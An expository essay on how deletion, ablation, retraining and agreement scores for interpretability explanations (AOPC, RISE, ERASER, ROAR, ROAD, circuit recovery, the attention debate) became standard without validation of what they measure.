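# How evaluation measures became standard in interpretability research without validation

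## What an interpretability test is supposed to measure

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. This research is needed because nobody writes the rules that a neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots, follows. Developers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good, but they usually don't know what method those numbers end up encoding.

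Interpretability researchers try to recover all or part of that method. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that the results will let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predict how models will act in new situations. Explanations used for these purposes need to be right, so researchers score them, and it matters what the scores measure.

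A classifier that sorts photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves receives a picture and outputs a score for "wolf", say 0.95. One popular way to explain the score is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture in which the brightest pixels mattered most. A common method works backwards from the output through the network and computes, for each pixel, how much the wolf score would change if that pixel alone changed very slightly. Pixels that would change the score more appear brighter on the map.

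*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts a well-known case in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a husky–wolf classifier on pictures where the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Because they set up the classifier to rely on the snow, a heatmap that highlights the snow behind the animal would be correct. Anyone who checks a heatmap for that classifier therefore knows roughly what it should show.

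Nobody knows which pixels an ordinary image classifier uses. The training labels record only which animal is in each picture. A person could circle the muzzle and the ears, but that would only record what a person uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that if people understood the model well enough to mark the explanation, they would not need it. Their opinion paper on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, shaped much of the later vocabulary. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) still starts from the same lack of correct answers to compare against.

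A researcher with the network on disk can log every multiplication it performs, but the log can't serve as an answer key for explanations. People can't understand a network by reading a billion multiplications. An explanation has to leave out almost all of that detail, and the log doesn't show which details can be left out.

### Three kinds of explanation

A **feature attribution** scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. Saliency maps are attributions for images; for text, each word gets a score. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are among the most widely used methods. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that attributions indicate which inputs matter but not how the network processes them.

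**Sparse autoencoders** look inside. At any given layer, a network's activity on an input is a list of numbers, *h*, one for each unit. Reading the units one at a time works badly, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

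‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where D is the part that does the rebuilding. The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises large totals in *z*, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The entries of *z* are called features. They arrive without names, so a researcher or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common.

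A **circuit** is a subset of a model's internal components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The textbook example is continuing a repeated sequence: given A B C A B, a language model tends to predict C. In a small two-layer model, the circuit for this behaviour has two components. The first copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. The second, operating at the later B, uses that information to find C and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

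Researchers who use sparse autoencoders study an approximation of the model's activity. That approximation may work differently from the model, since two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Barez and colleagues conclude that a safety researcher who finds no "deception circuit" in the approximation cannot infer that the original has none.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

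Jacovi and Goldberg's main contribution was to insist on distinguishing **faithfulness** from **plausibility**. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, or how closely it matches the reasons people would give. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many papers conflated the two, and that most did not specify which one they were evaluating.

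An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce similar ones, but nothing in the training ties them to the classifier's reasons. If such a system predicted that a defendant would reoffend, a judge could mistake its fluent explanation for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting. This seems right, because an absurd explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

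Better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful. In one thought experiment, a heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible and distrust it when it does not. Their decisions improve, even though every map misreports which words the model relied on.

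*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map could easily find it convincing, but a map that would serve equally well for a flute cannot explain why the model answered "husky". Researchers have also misread internal units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found units in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning when judged by the texts that activated them most. On a different collection of texts, the same units seemed to do something entirely different.

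How, then, does anyone test for faithfulness? Researchers test for something that ought to follow from it. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests of their day:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently therefore fails.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations jump about when the input barely changes therefore fails.
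- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Removing the parts ranked highest should therefore change the output, which is the idea behind the deletion curve.

None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour can rely on very different computations, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. A method that explains the two models differently may therefore be correct, but a test that assumes identical predictions should have identical explanations would wrongly penalise it.

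There is a further problem, which is that "what the model actually does" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the wolf photograph scores 0.95. One explanation names the snow and a rival names the trees. Blacking out parts of the picture gives these (invented) scores:

| Part named | Score with only that part visible | Score with only that part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Trees | 0.20 | 0.65 |

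Snow is the better explanation if a faithful explanation should name what supports the score by itself, because the snow alone keeps the score at 0.60. If it should name what the score depends on, trees are better, because removing them lowers the score by 0.30 and removing the snow lowers it by only 0.05. Researchers use both tests, calling the first sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these measures and a third established one can rank explanations in opposite orders.

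They do not conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. They argue that everyone shares the same incomplete requirement, that the explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, and that the measures differ in what they treat the explanation as a claim about. Researchers then have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's intended use. This seems right, but it leaves room for researchers to pick whichever test favours their own method. In the case study, on the reasons that US lenders must give to rejected applicants, the intended use settled only some of the choices. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter. It notes that most work still defines faithfulness informally, and proposes that an attribution count as faithful only relative to a stated set of changes to the input or the model's internal concepts. The attribution must predict the effects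 of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the changes must not push the model outside the conditions it met in training.

### Constructs, proxy measures and the bathroom scale

Researchers in other sciences have long had to measure things they cannot see, and they have terms for the ways this goes wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these terms to computer scientists. A **construct** is the property a measure is meant to capture. The interesting ones, such as intelligence, aggression or faithfulness, cannot be observed directly. A **proxy measure** is an easily computed quantity that stands in for the construct, as income often does for social and economic status.

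If a bathroom scale gives 70 kilograms on tiles and 64 on carpet, it lacks **reliability**, which is consistency when irrelevant conditions change. If it always gives 73 for a person who weighs 70, it is reliable but wrong. **Validity** is whether a measure captures the construct people use it to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

Each reading is the true weight plus an error, *ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*. With many readings, the average approaches *h* if the errors average zero, but *h* + 3 if they average three kilograms. In the second case, more readings only make the wrong answer look more precise. A score averaged over ten thousand images has the same weakness. Its narrow margin of error shows that the average is stable, but not whether the score tracks faithfulness.

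A perfectly accurate scale is valid for measuring weight but poor for judging fitness, because a muscular athlete would score badly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks. It adopts the view that validity depends on the claim a score has to support as well as on the score itself. It quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, whose 1955 paper founded much of psychology's practice of construct validation: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a deletion score might be good evidence about which pixels a classifier reacts to but bad evidence that the classifier is safe to deploy.

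Jacobs and Wallach retell a case in which such a mistake did harm. Models in the US healthcare system selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that patients who cost more need more care. But cost also depends on access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, and that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Even excellent predictions of cost would not have fixed the problem.

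### What would count as validation

Testing an explanation, such as a heatmap, means checking whether it is right. Validating a measure is a different task, which is to check whether the measure reliably scores right heatmaps higher than wrong ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls this task meta-evaluation, and three kinds of evidence are relevant to it.

The most direct way to check a measure is a known-answer test. Researchers can plant a known cause of a model's behavior, or compile a simple program into a network's weights so that they know exactly how the network works. They can then take a correct explanation, introduce varying amounts of error into copies of it, and see whether the measure ranks the more accurate copies higher. Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods that succeed on small toy models may not carry over to the large ones that matter for safety, and the same might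 be true of measures.

Researchers use controls to find out what score a worthless explanation would get. In a random-network control, they run the same analysis on a network with randomised weights, which contains no learned mechanism. If the scores are about as high as on the trained network, the measure is not responding to the learned mechanism. For a circuit, an obvious control is a random set of components of the same size. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines of this kind among the field's persistent problems.

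The last kind of evidence is prediction of an outside outcome, which Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity. They require that the outcome not already be part of the measure. For example, a test could check whether high-scoring explanations help people forecast the model's failures on new inputs, or build an input that fools it, better than low-scoring ones do. Sharkey and colleagues set the highest standard as practical tasks that nobody has cherry-picked, with a fair comparison against other methods, and report that such evaluations are relatively uncommon. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, likewise want claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The punctuation heatmap shows why the outcome must match the claim. Users' success is the right outcome for testing whether explanations help users, but testing faithfulness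 requires an outcome about the model that a false explanation would lead people to predict incorrectly.

Agreement with another measure is weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because both measures may share the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach accept it only where someone has already validated the other measure. Otherwise, they say, it can create a false sense of security.

A measure is **entrenched** when researchers use it mainly because earlier papers did, and doubts about it do not change practice. Popularity alone does not establish entrenchment, because good measures become popular too, and keeping to one measure lets researchers compare results across papers. Stronger signs are that papers cite precedent instead of justifying the measure ("following earlier work, we report...") and that researchers keep using it after published criticism without answering the criticism or changing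 the procedure. A reasoned defence, or a switch to a corrected version, would count against entrenchment.

That researchers keep using a measure out of habit doesn't show whether it is valid, since people can use an accurate thermometer out of habit too. Jacovi and Goldberg gave a small hint of such entrenchment in a 2020 footnote about the assumption that parts of an input contribute independently. They wrote that the assumption had come under justified scrutiny and that they did not necessarily endorse it, but that parts of the literature used it nevertheless. This is one remark about one assumption, and establishing a pattern would require counting what papers actually do.

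## The published record of deletion and ablation tests

The deletion curve goes back to an informal check on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). The paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a way of making heatmaps. LRP passes a classifier's output score back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until every pixel has a share. The check was meant to test whether the pixels with large shares mattered to the classifier.

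Nearly every pixel in their digits was either black (1) or white (−1), so they could "delete" a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the pixels with the highest shares first, and slowly when they started with pixels whose share was close to zero. LRP had marked the blank space on the left of a three as evidence, so flipping the highest-share pixels filled in that space and turned the three into an eight.

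Bach and colleagues tested heatmaps this way because the obvious alternative, checking whether a heatmap stays inside the digit's outline, would have penalised LRP for highlighting blank space that the classifier did use. They called their analysis "semi-quantitative" and thought digits gave their method a mild advantage, since networks learn digits well and may read them much as people do. They also warned that photographs would need more care, because a grey box that hides a flower would not hide a grey road or a koala's fur. It also helped that they had trained the network on digits with random black and white specks, so images with some wrong pixels resembled its training data.

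### Region perturbation

In the same year Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the check into a measure for colour photographs. All five of them had also worked on LRP. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet asked how to judge heatmaps objectively. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their heatmap values.
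2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random value and record the classifier's score.
3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier ones scrambled, until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) are gone.
4. Repeat everything ten times with fresh random values, and average over 5,040 images.

The summary score is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with *k* running from 0 to L

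In this formula, f is the classifier's score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* squares are removed, L is the total number of squares removed, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. For example, with invented numbers, a wolf score might fall from 0.95 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 as the first three squares are removed. The drops from the intact image's score are 0, 0.25, 0.55 and 0.75, so the AOPC is 1.55 / 4, or about 0.39. If a second heatmap ranks the squares differently and the scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, its AOPC is about 0.19, so the first heatmap ranks higher.

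Samek and colleagues said they used random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if destroying it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They also included a random ordering of the squares as a control.

LRP beat two rival methods on all three image collections. Samek and colleagues argued that the test did not favour their own method, because it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance, and LRP rests on a separate principle. Consistent with the ranking, they also reported that LRP's heatmaps compressed into smaller files, which they took as a sign of less noise, and that AOPC tracked accuracy while a network was learning to classify small images. Neither result is strong evidence of faithfulness. A heatmap with little noise can still be wrong, and a better-trained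 network is usually more confident, so its score has further to fall whatever the heatmap looks like.

In one odd result, on the SUN397 photographs, ranking squares by the network's gradients did worse than ranking them at random. Samek and colleagues' explanation was that these photographs differed from the network's training set, so the gradients described how the network behaved on images it had not learned to handle properly. The same problem may affect the test itself, because a photograph with a hundred squares of random noise also differs from the training set.

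### The first warning, and RISE

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, ran into this problem when they used deletion to produce explanations. They had a computer search for the smallest region whose deletion would stop a network from recognising an object, which they called the deletion game. The search adjusts a mask *m*, equal to 1 where the image stays and 0 where it goes, to minimise

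λ‖1 − *m*‖₁ + f(Φ(*x*; *m*))

where Φ(*x*; *m*) is the image after deletion. The first term penalises deleting a lot, and the second is whatever score remains. A matching "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score up.

Fong and Vedaldi's search produced some masks that lowered the network's score without hiding the object. In one photograph, the mask left a pole visible and put sharp marks in the sky. In another, it drew swirls along the rim of a cup. These masks did not show what the network had relied on. Fong and Vedaldi explained that networks can respond strangely to images that would almost never occur in normal use. Researchers call these **out-of-distribution inputs**, meaning inputs unlike the training data. To reduce the problem, Fong and Vedaldi made their masks smooth, shifted them at random, and usually deleted parts of the image by blurring them,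 since noise and flat colour produced such artefacts more easily.

*REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, traces today's deletion scores to these two games. Later researchers used the area under a curve to score any heatmap, without searching for a mask. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the scores their familiar form in *RISE*. For the **deletion** score, they set pixels to zero in batches, from highest-ranked to lowest, until none are left. They plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. For **insertion**, they start with a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

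The deletion score is close to AOPC with the direction reversed. If both use the same steps and replacement values, the average score along the deletion curve equals f(x⁽⁰⁾) − AOPC. In practice the two differ because Petsiuk and colleagues delete the whole image and replace pixels with zeros, while Samek and colleagues used noise.

Petsiuk and colleagues justified the scores much as Bach and colleagues had. Many evaluations at the time compared heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. But a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score worse against a box around the car. Petsiuk and colleagues called their two scores "causal metrics", on the intuition that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision.

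This is a good argument against the boxes. It gives weaker support for deletion, because the score can also fall when a removal introduces something new. Petsiuk and colleagues recognized this risk, noting that a classifier may detect a balloon if the first region restored to a blank canvas happens to be oval. They therefore used blur for insertion, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they still replaced pixels with constant values, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings, and "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But a quick fall in the score is evidence for a heatmap only if the loss of the highlighted content caused it, which is harder to establish when the replacement was chosen to fool the classifier.

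On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion (lower is better) with a standard network. LIME scored 0.122 and Grad-CAM, another popular heatmap method, scored 0.123. RISE also scored best on insertion (higher is better), with 0.727 against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE makes its heatmaps by dimming random parts of an image towards zero and recording the classifier's response, and the deletion score is calculated in nearly the same way. Its good result may reflect this similarity as well as any greater faithfulness.

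The deletion and insertion scores spread along with their code. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) was already using what it called "the standard implementation" from the RISE repository. The same paper found that blurring a heatmap improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. It reported its own method's deletion results without blur and its insertion results with blur. If both scores tracked the same property, blurring should not improve one and worsen the other.

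### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues brought removal scores to language models with ERASER, a benchmark of text tasks that also includes rationales marked by people. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, credit them with codifying comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let *x* be the text, *r* the words that the explanation picks out, and f the model's probability for its original answer. Then

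comprehensiveness = f(*x*) − f(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = f(*x*) − f(*r* alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's probability for its answer drops a lot when the chosen words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning it drops little when only those words are kept. In the wolf example, the snow has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.35, and the trees have 0.30 and 0.75. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the drops over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and called the result AOPC, the name Samek and colleagues had used.

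Cutting words out of a sentence leaves fragments that may never have appeared in a model's training data. Sarpong and Commey list this as the main limitation of both scores.

### Retraining, and the objections to it

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) raised the out-of-distribution problem as an objection to the evaluation itself. A classifier's score may fall after deletion because the classifier lost information it was using or because it was not trained on images with missing regions, and the deletion curve does not show which.

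RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest in every image of the dataset with an uninformative value. It then trains a new network on the altered images, so that the network can adapt to the missing pixels, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops by more than it does after removing random pixels, the heatmaps had identified important pixels. Because training involves chance, the procedure was repeated five times for each heatmap method and each fraction of pixels removed.

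Hooker and colleagues also tested the test. They generated artificial data in which each example is a list of sixteen numbers:

**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + *ε*/10, with label 1 if *z* > 0 and label 0 otherwise

Only *z* determines the label, and **a** is zero except in its first four places, so only four of the sixteen numbers carry information about the label. The test removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made a worthless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the numbers were gone, when only the four informative ones remained. This is a known-answer test of the measure, which AOPC and the RISE scores were introduced without, though an input of sixteen numbers is much simpler than a photograph.

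ROAR results are hard to interpret when data are redundant, as the method's inventors acknowledged. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful explanation highlights that word. But when the word is removed and the model is retrained, it can use "liked" instead and remain accurate, so the faithful explanation appears to fail. When accuracy barely drops, either the explanation is bad or the data are redundant, and ROAR cannot distinguish between the two.

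Madsen and colleagues' solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanation after each round of removal, so that "liked" can be ranked as important in a later round. On the sixteen-number data, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, it matched the correct removal order, while plain ROAR did worse. Across eight text datasets and two types of model, they found no attribution method that was consistently better than the others.

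The paper by Madsen and colleagues also shows how the test's role had changed since 2015. They quote Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, then adopt what they call the definition of Samek and Hooker, under which removing important information should reduce a model's performance more than removing random information. They describe such definitions as proxies, but using a test as the definition of faithfulness makes it hard to ask whether the test measures faithfulness.

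Other researchers objected to the retraining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that AOPC measures a particular network, while ROAR measures a series of new ones, so its results reveal more about which features are informative in the dataset. For anyone auditing a specific model, this is the most damaging objection. Suppose a network relies on snow and its heatmaps correctly highlight snow. They would still score poorly under ROAR if a new network could classify the pictures by the animals' ears with the snow removed.

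*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the deleted pixels as a clue. If a heatmap traces the outline of a wolf, deleting those pixels leaves a wolf-shaped hole that the network can learn to associate with the label "wolf".

Retraining also took a lot of compute. The experiment in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) covered eight methods, five fractions and three repeats, which required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the test used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used CIFAR-10 for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, a retrained network kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed.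 This may be because the heatmaps were poor or because the images contained redundant information.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tried to address these objections together in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They found that the shape of the removed region leaked enough information to strongly affect the results. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed region hard to detect. The original network can then classify the images without retraining, which takes up to 99% less computation. ROAD thus returns to testing the network that people want explained, but it assumes that the network processes the filled-in images much as it would normal ones.

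Smooth heatmaps still seem to have an unfair advantage. There were signs of this in the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment, where two methods scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, and the gap closed when its heatmaps were smooth too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in both ROAR and ROAD. It also lists eleven papers, from 2019 to 2025, that used ROAR to compare attribution methods, and four that drew on ROAR to develop new metrics. ERASER is one of the four, although its removal scores use the original model and omit the retraining that ROAR was designed to add.

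### The same logic inside models

Researchers who study circuits use a test called ablation, in which they remove internal components and see what changes. It closely resembles the deletion test, but that does not show that one came from the other.

The best-known example is a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, *Interpretability in the Wild*, of the small language model GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model tends to continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues attributed this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, out of 144 in the model. To test it, they kept the circuit and replaced the output of the other heads with an average taken over similar sentences with different names. They then measured F, how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", as a difference between the two names' raw scores:

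share recovered = F(circuit) / F(whole model)

The whole model's F was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%, which is where the widely quoted 87% comes from. The multilayer perceptrons, the model's other main component type, kept running during the test, so the figure does not show that the circuit's 26 attention heads can do the task alone.

A circuit can recover a higher share of the model's score while describing the model less accurately. Wang and colleagues found some heads that push against the right name, and leaving these out of the circuit would tend to raise its score. They therefore judged the circuit by how close its score came to the model's, in either direction, and added two criteria. The circuit and the model should still behave alike after losing the same components, and every head in the circuit should be needed. They wrote that the results supported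 their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it, which the 87% figure does not show.

Sparse autoencoders get a similar test. A researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, swaps the activity *h* at one layer for the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next word. The usual summary compares this with wiping out the layer's activity altogether:

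loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L is the model's prediction error when *h* is replaced with zeros, when *h* is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, or when the model is left intact. Suppose these three errors are 13, 3.5 and 3. The autoencoder then recovers (13 − 3.5) / (13 − 3), or 95%, of the loss. But an increase in error from 3 to 3.5 could be a serious loss of ability for a language model, and the percentage is high mainly because replacing *h* with zeros raises the error so much. The score also doesn't measure whether the names people give to the features are right.

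| Test | What the researcher removes | What goes in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation | Top-ranked squares | Random values |
| Deletion (RISE) | Top-ranked pixels | Zeros |
| Comprehensiveness | Chosen words | Nothing |
| Circuit recovery | Components outside the circuit | Average activity |
| Loss recovered | Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild | The reconstruction |

The out-of-distribution objection also applies to the last two rows. Averaging activations over many sentences may create a pattern that no real sentence produces and that the later layers were never trained to handle.

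### From custom to training target

Recent papers often present deletion as settled practice. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, trained a classifier to detect a group of muscle diseases in MRI scans. They checked its heatmaps partly by incremental deletion, which they list among "well-established" and "widely adopted" approaches. They ran the curve twice, removing the most relevant features first and then the least relevant first, and averaged the gap:

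degradation score = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (score after removing the *i* least relevant − score after removing the *i* most relevant)

They repeat the usual rationale for deletion, that removing the critical features should reduce the model's performance most. They also warn that overlap between a heatmap and a doctor's outline is not enough to validate an explanation, and they asked seven radiologists for their judgement. Deletion was therefore only part of their evidence, but its credibility as a measure rested largely on earlier use. Sarpong and Commey likewise call insertion and deletion curves "a standard evaluation tool", but add that both depend strongly on the replacement value.

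Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, measure how steadily a prediction from tabular data weakens as they replace the top-ranked columns with averages. They state that deletion metrics cannot establish whether an explanation has found the features that generate the labels, so they use artificial data to test that. A stripped-down version of their model scored higher on the deletion measure than the full version (0.610 against 0.530), despite its lower accuracy (76% against 90%). They conclude that researchers should read such scores together with accuracy.

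Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, go furthest in the other direction. They train a network to produce heatmaps that do well on deletion and insertion, which they introduce as "common and widely-used" metrics. Its training minimises

λ_del · deletion − λ_ins · insertion

Both scores depend on the order of the pixels, which changes in discrete steps, so ordinary training cannot optimise them directly. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a soft one, in which a pixel can be partly in the top group. They expected that ranking single pixels would exploit weaknesses of the classifier, much as Fong and Vedaldi's masks had, so they rank larger regions, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated bright spots.

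On one image classifier, their explainer scored 0.138 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.122 after three steps of fine-tuning on each test image. The best rival, a method called TIS, scored 0.142. The fine-tuned explainer also beat TIS on insertion, where higher is better, by 0.649 to 0.638. TIS still led on two measures that were not part of the training objective. Both are based on how the classifier's confidence changes when an image is darkened according to the heatmap's values. With a second classifier, the fine-tuned explainer led on one of these two measures.

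Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxy measures with known shortcomings. They also report gains on ROAD, on another attribution metric and on a benchmark of object outlines, as evidence that the improvement is more than an artefact of the training objective. But ROAD is itself a removal test, and the outline benchmark measures whether a heatmap covers the object. Bach and colleagues declined to use that criterion in 2015 because a classifier may rely on something other than the object.

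## The published record of agreement, plausibility and description scores

A deletion test requires running the model repeatedly on inputs with parts removed. It is easier to compare an explanation with something that already exists, such as another method's explanation or the words a person has highlighted.

Comparing two methods gives an agreement score. For text, researchers often use Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of words and checks whether both methods put them in the same order:

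τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose three methods rank the words of the review "A truly dull film" by importance:

| Word | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| truly | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| film | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A and B differ only in the order of "truly" and "film", one pair out of six, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A and C both rank "dull" first but put the other three words in opposite orders, so τ is (3 − 3) / 6, or 0. Their heatmaps will still look alike if "dull" has by far the highest score in each.

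### The attention debate

A dispute about attention led researchers to use agreement as a test of explanations. Many text classifiers of the 2010s turned each word into a list of numbers, *hₜ*, and based their answer on a weighted average of the lists, Σ αₜ*hₜ*. The weights αₜ, called attention weights, add up to 1, and the network computes them separately for each text. Many papers printed them as heatmaps, on the assumption that a word with a large weight was a reason for the answer.

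Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, wrote that as far as they knew nobody had formally tested this assumption, and added that one of them had relied on it himself. They reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first property, they used the gradient, which is how much the output changes when a word's input changes very slightly, and leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when one word is deleted. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text forwards and backwards, so that each *hₜ* also carries information about the surrounding words. Average τ between its attention weights and the gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. In a simpler model that processes each word separately,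 it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

This difference may explain the low figures. In a BiLSTM, the list at the position of "film" may hold much of what the network took from "dull". A large weight at that position therefore doesn't show that the network relied on the word "film", although a heatmap makes it look that way.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both.

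Jain and Wallace cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out should not count as "ground truth", that how much correlation to demand was subjective, and that unimportant words might add noise to τ. But they pointed out that such noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out. This is a useful control, although gradients and leave-one-out would tend to agree anyway because both measure how the output responds to a change in a word. The case for using them as the standard rested on what Jain and Wallace called their "face validity", a term psychologists use when a measure looks, on inspection, as if it measures the right thing.

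Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They called the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the substitute weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had instead detached the attention weights and changed them separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The existence of substitutes was also unsurprising, because an average IMDb film review in the data has 179 tokens, and 179 weights can combine in many ways to give the same single score.

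Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete rival models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They succeeded, although on most datasets the weights could not differ from the original's as much as the earlier experiment had implied. They then froze each set of weights and used it in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the IMDb reviews, this network scored 0.905 (F1, a measure of accuracy) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the rival's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for judging a review. Containing this information is a weaker property than faithfulness, since weights can help a second network without showing what the first one used.

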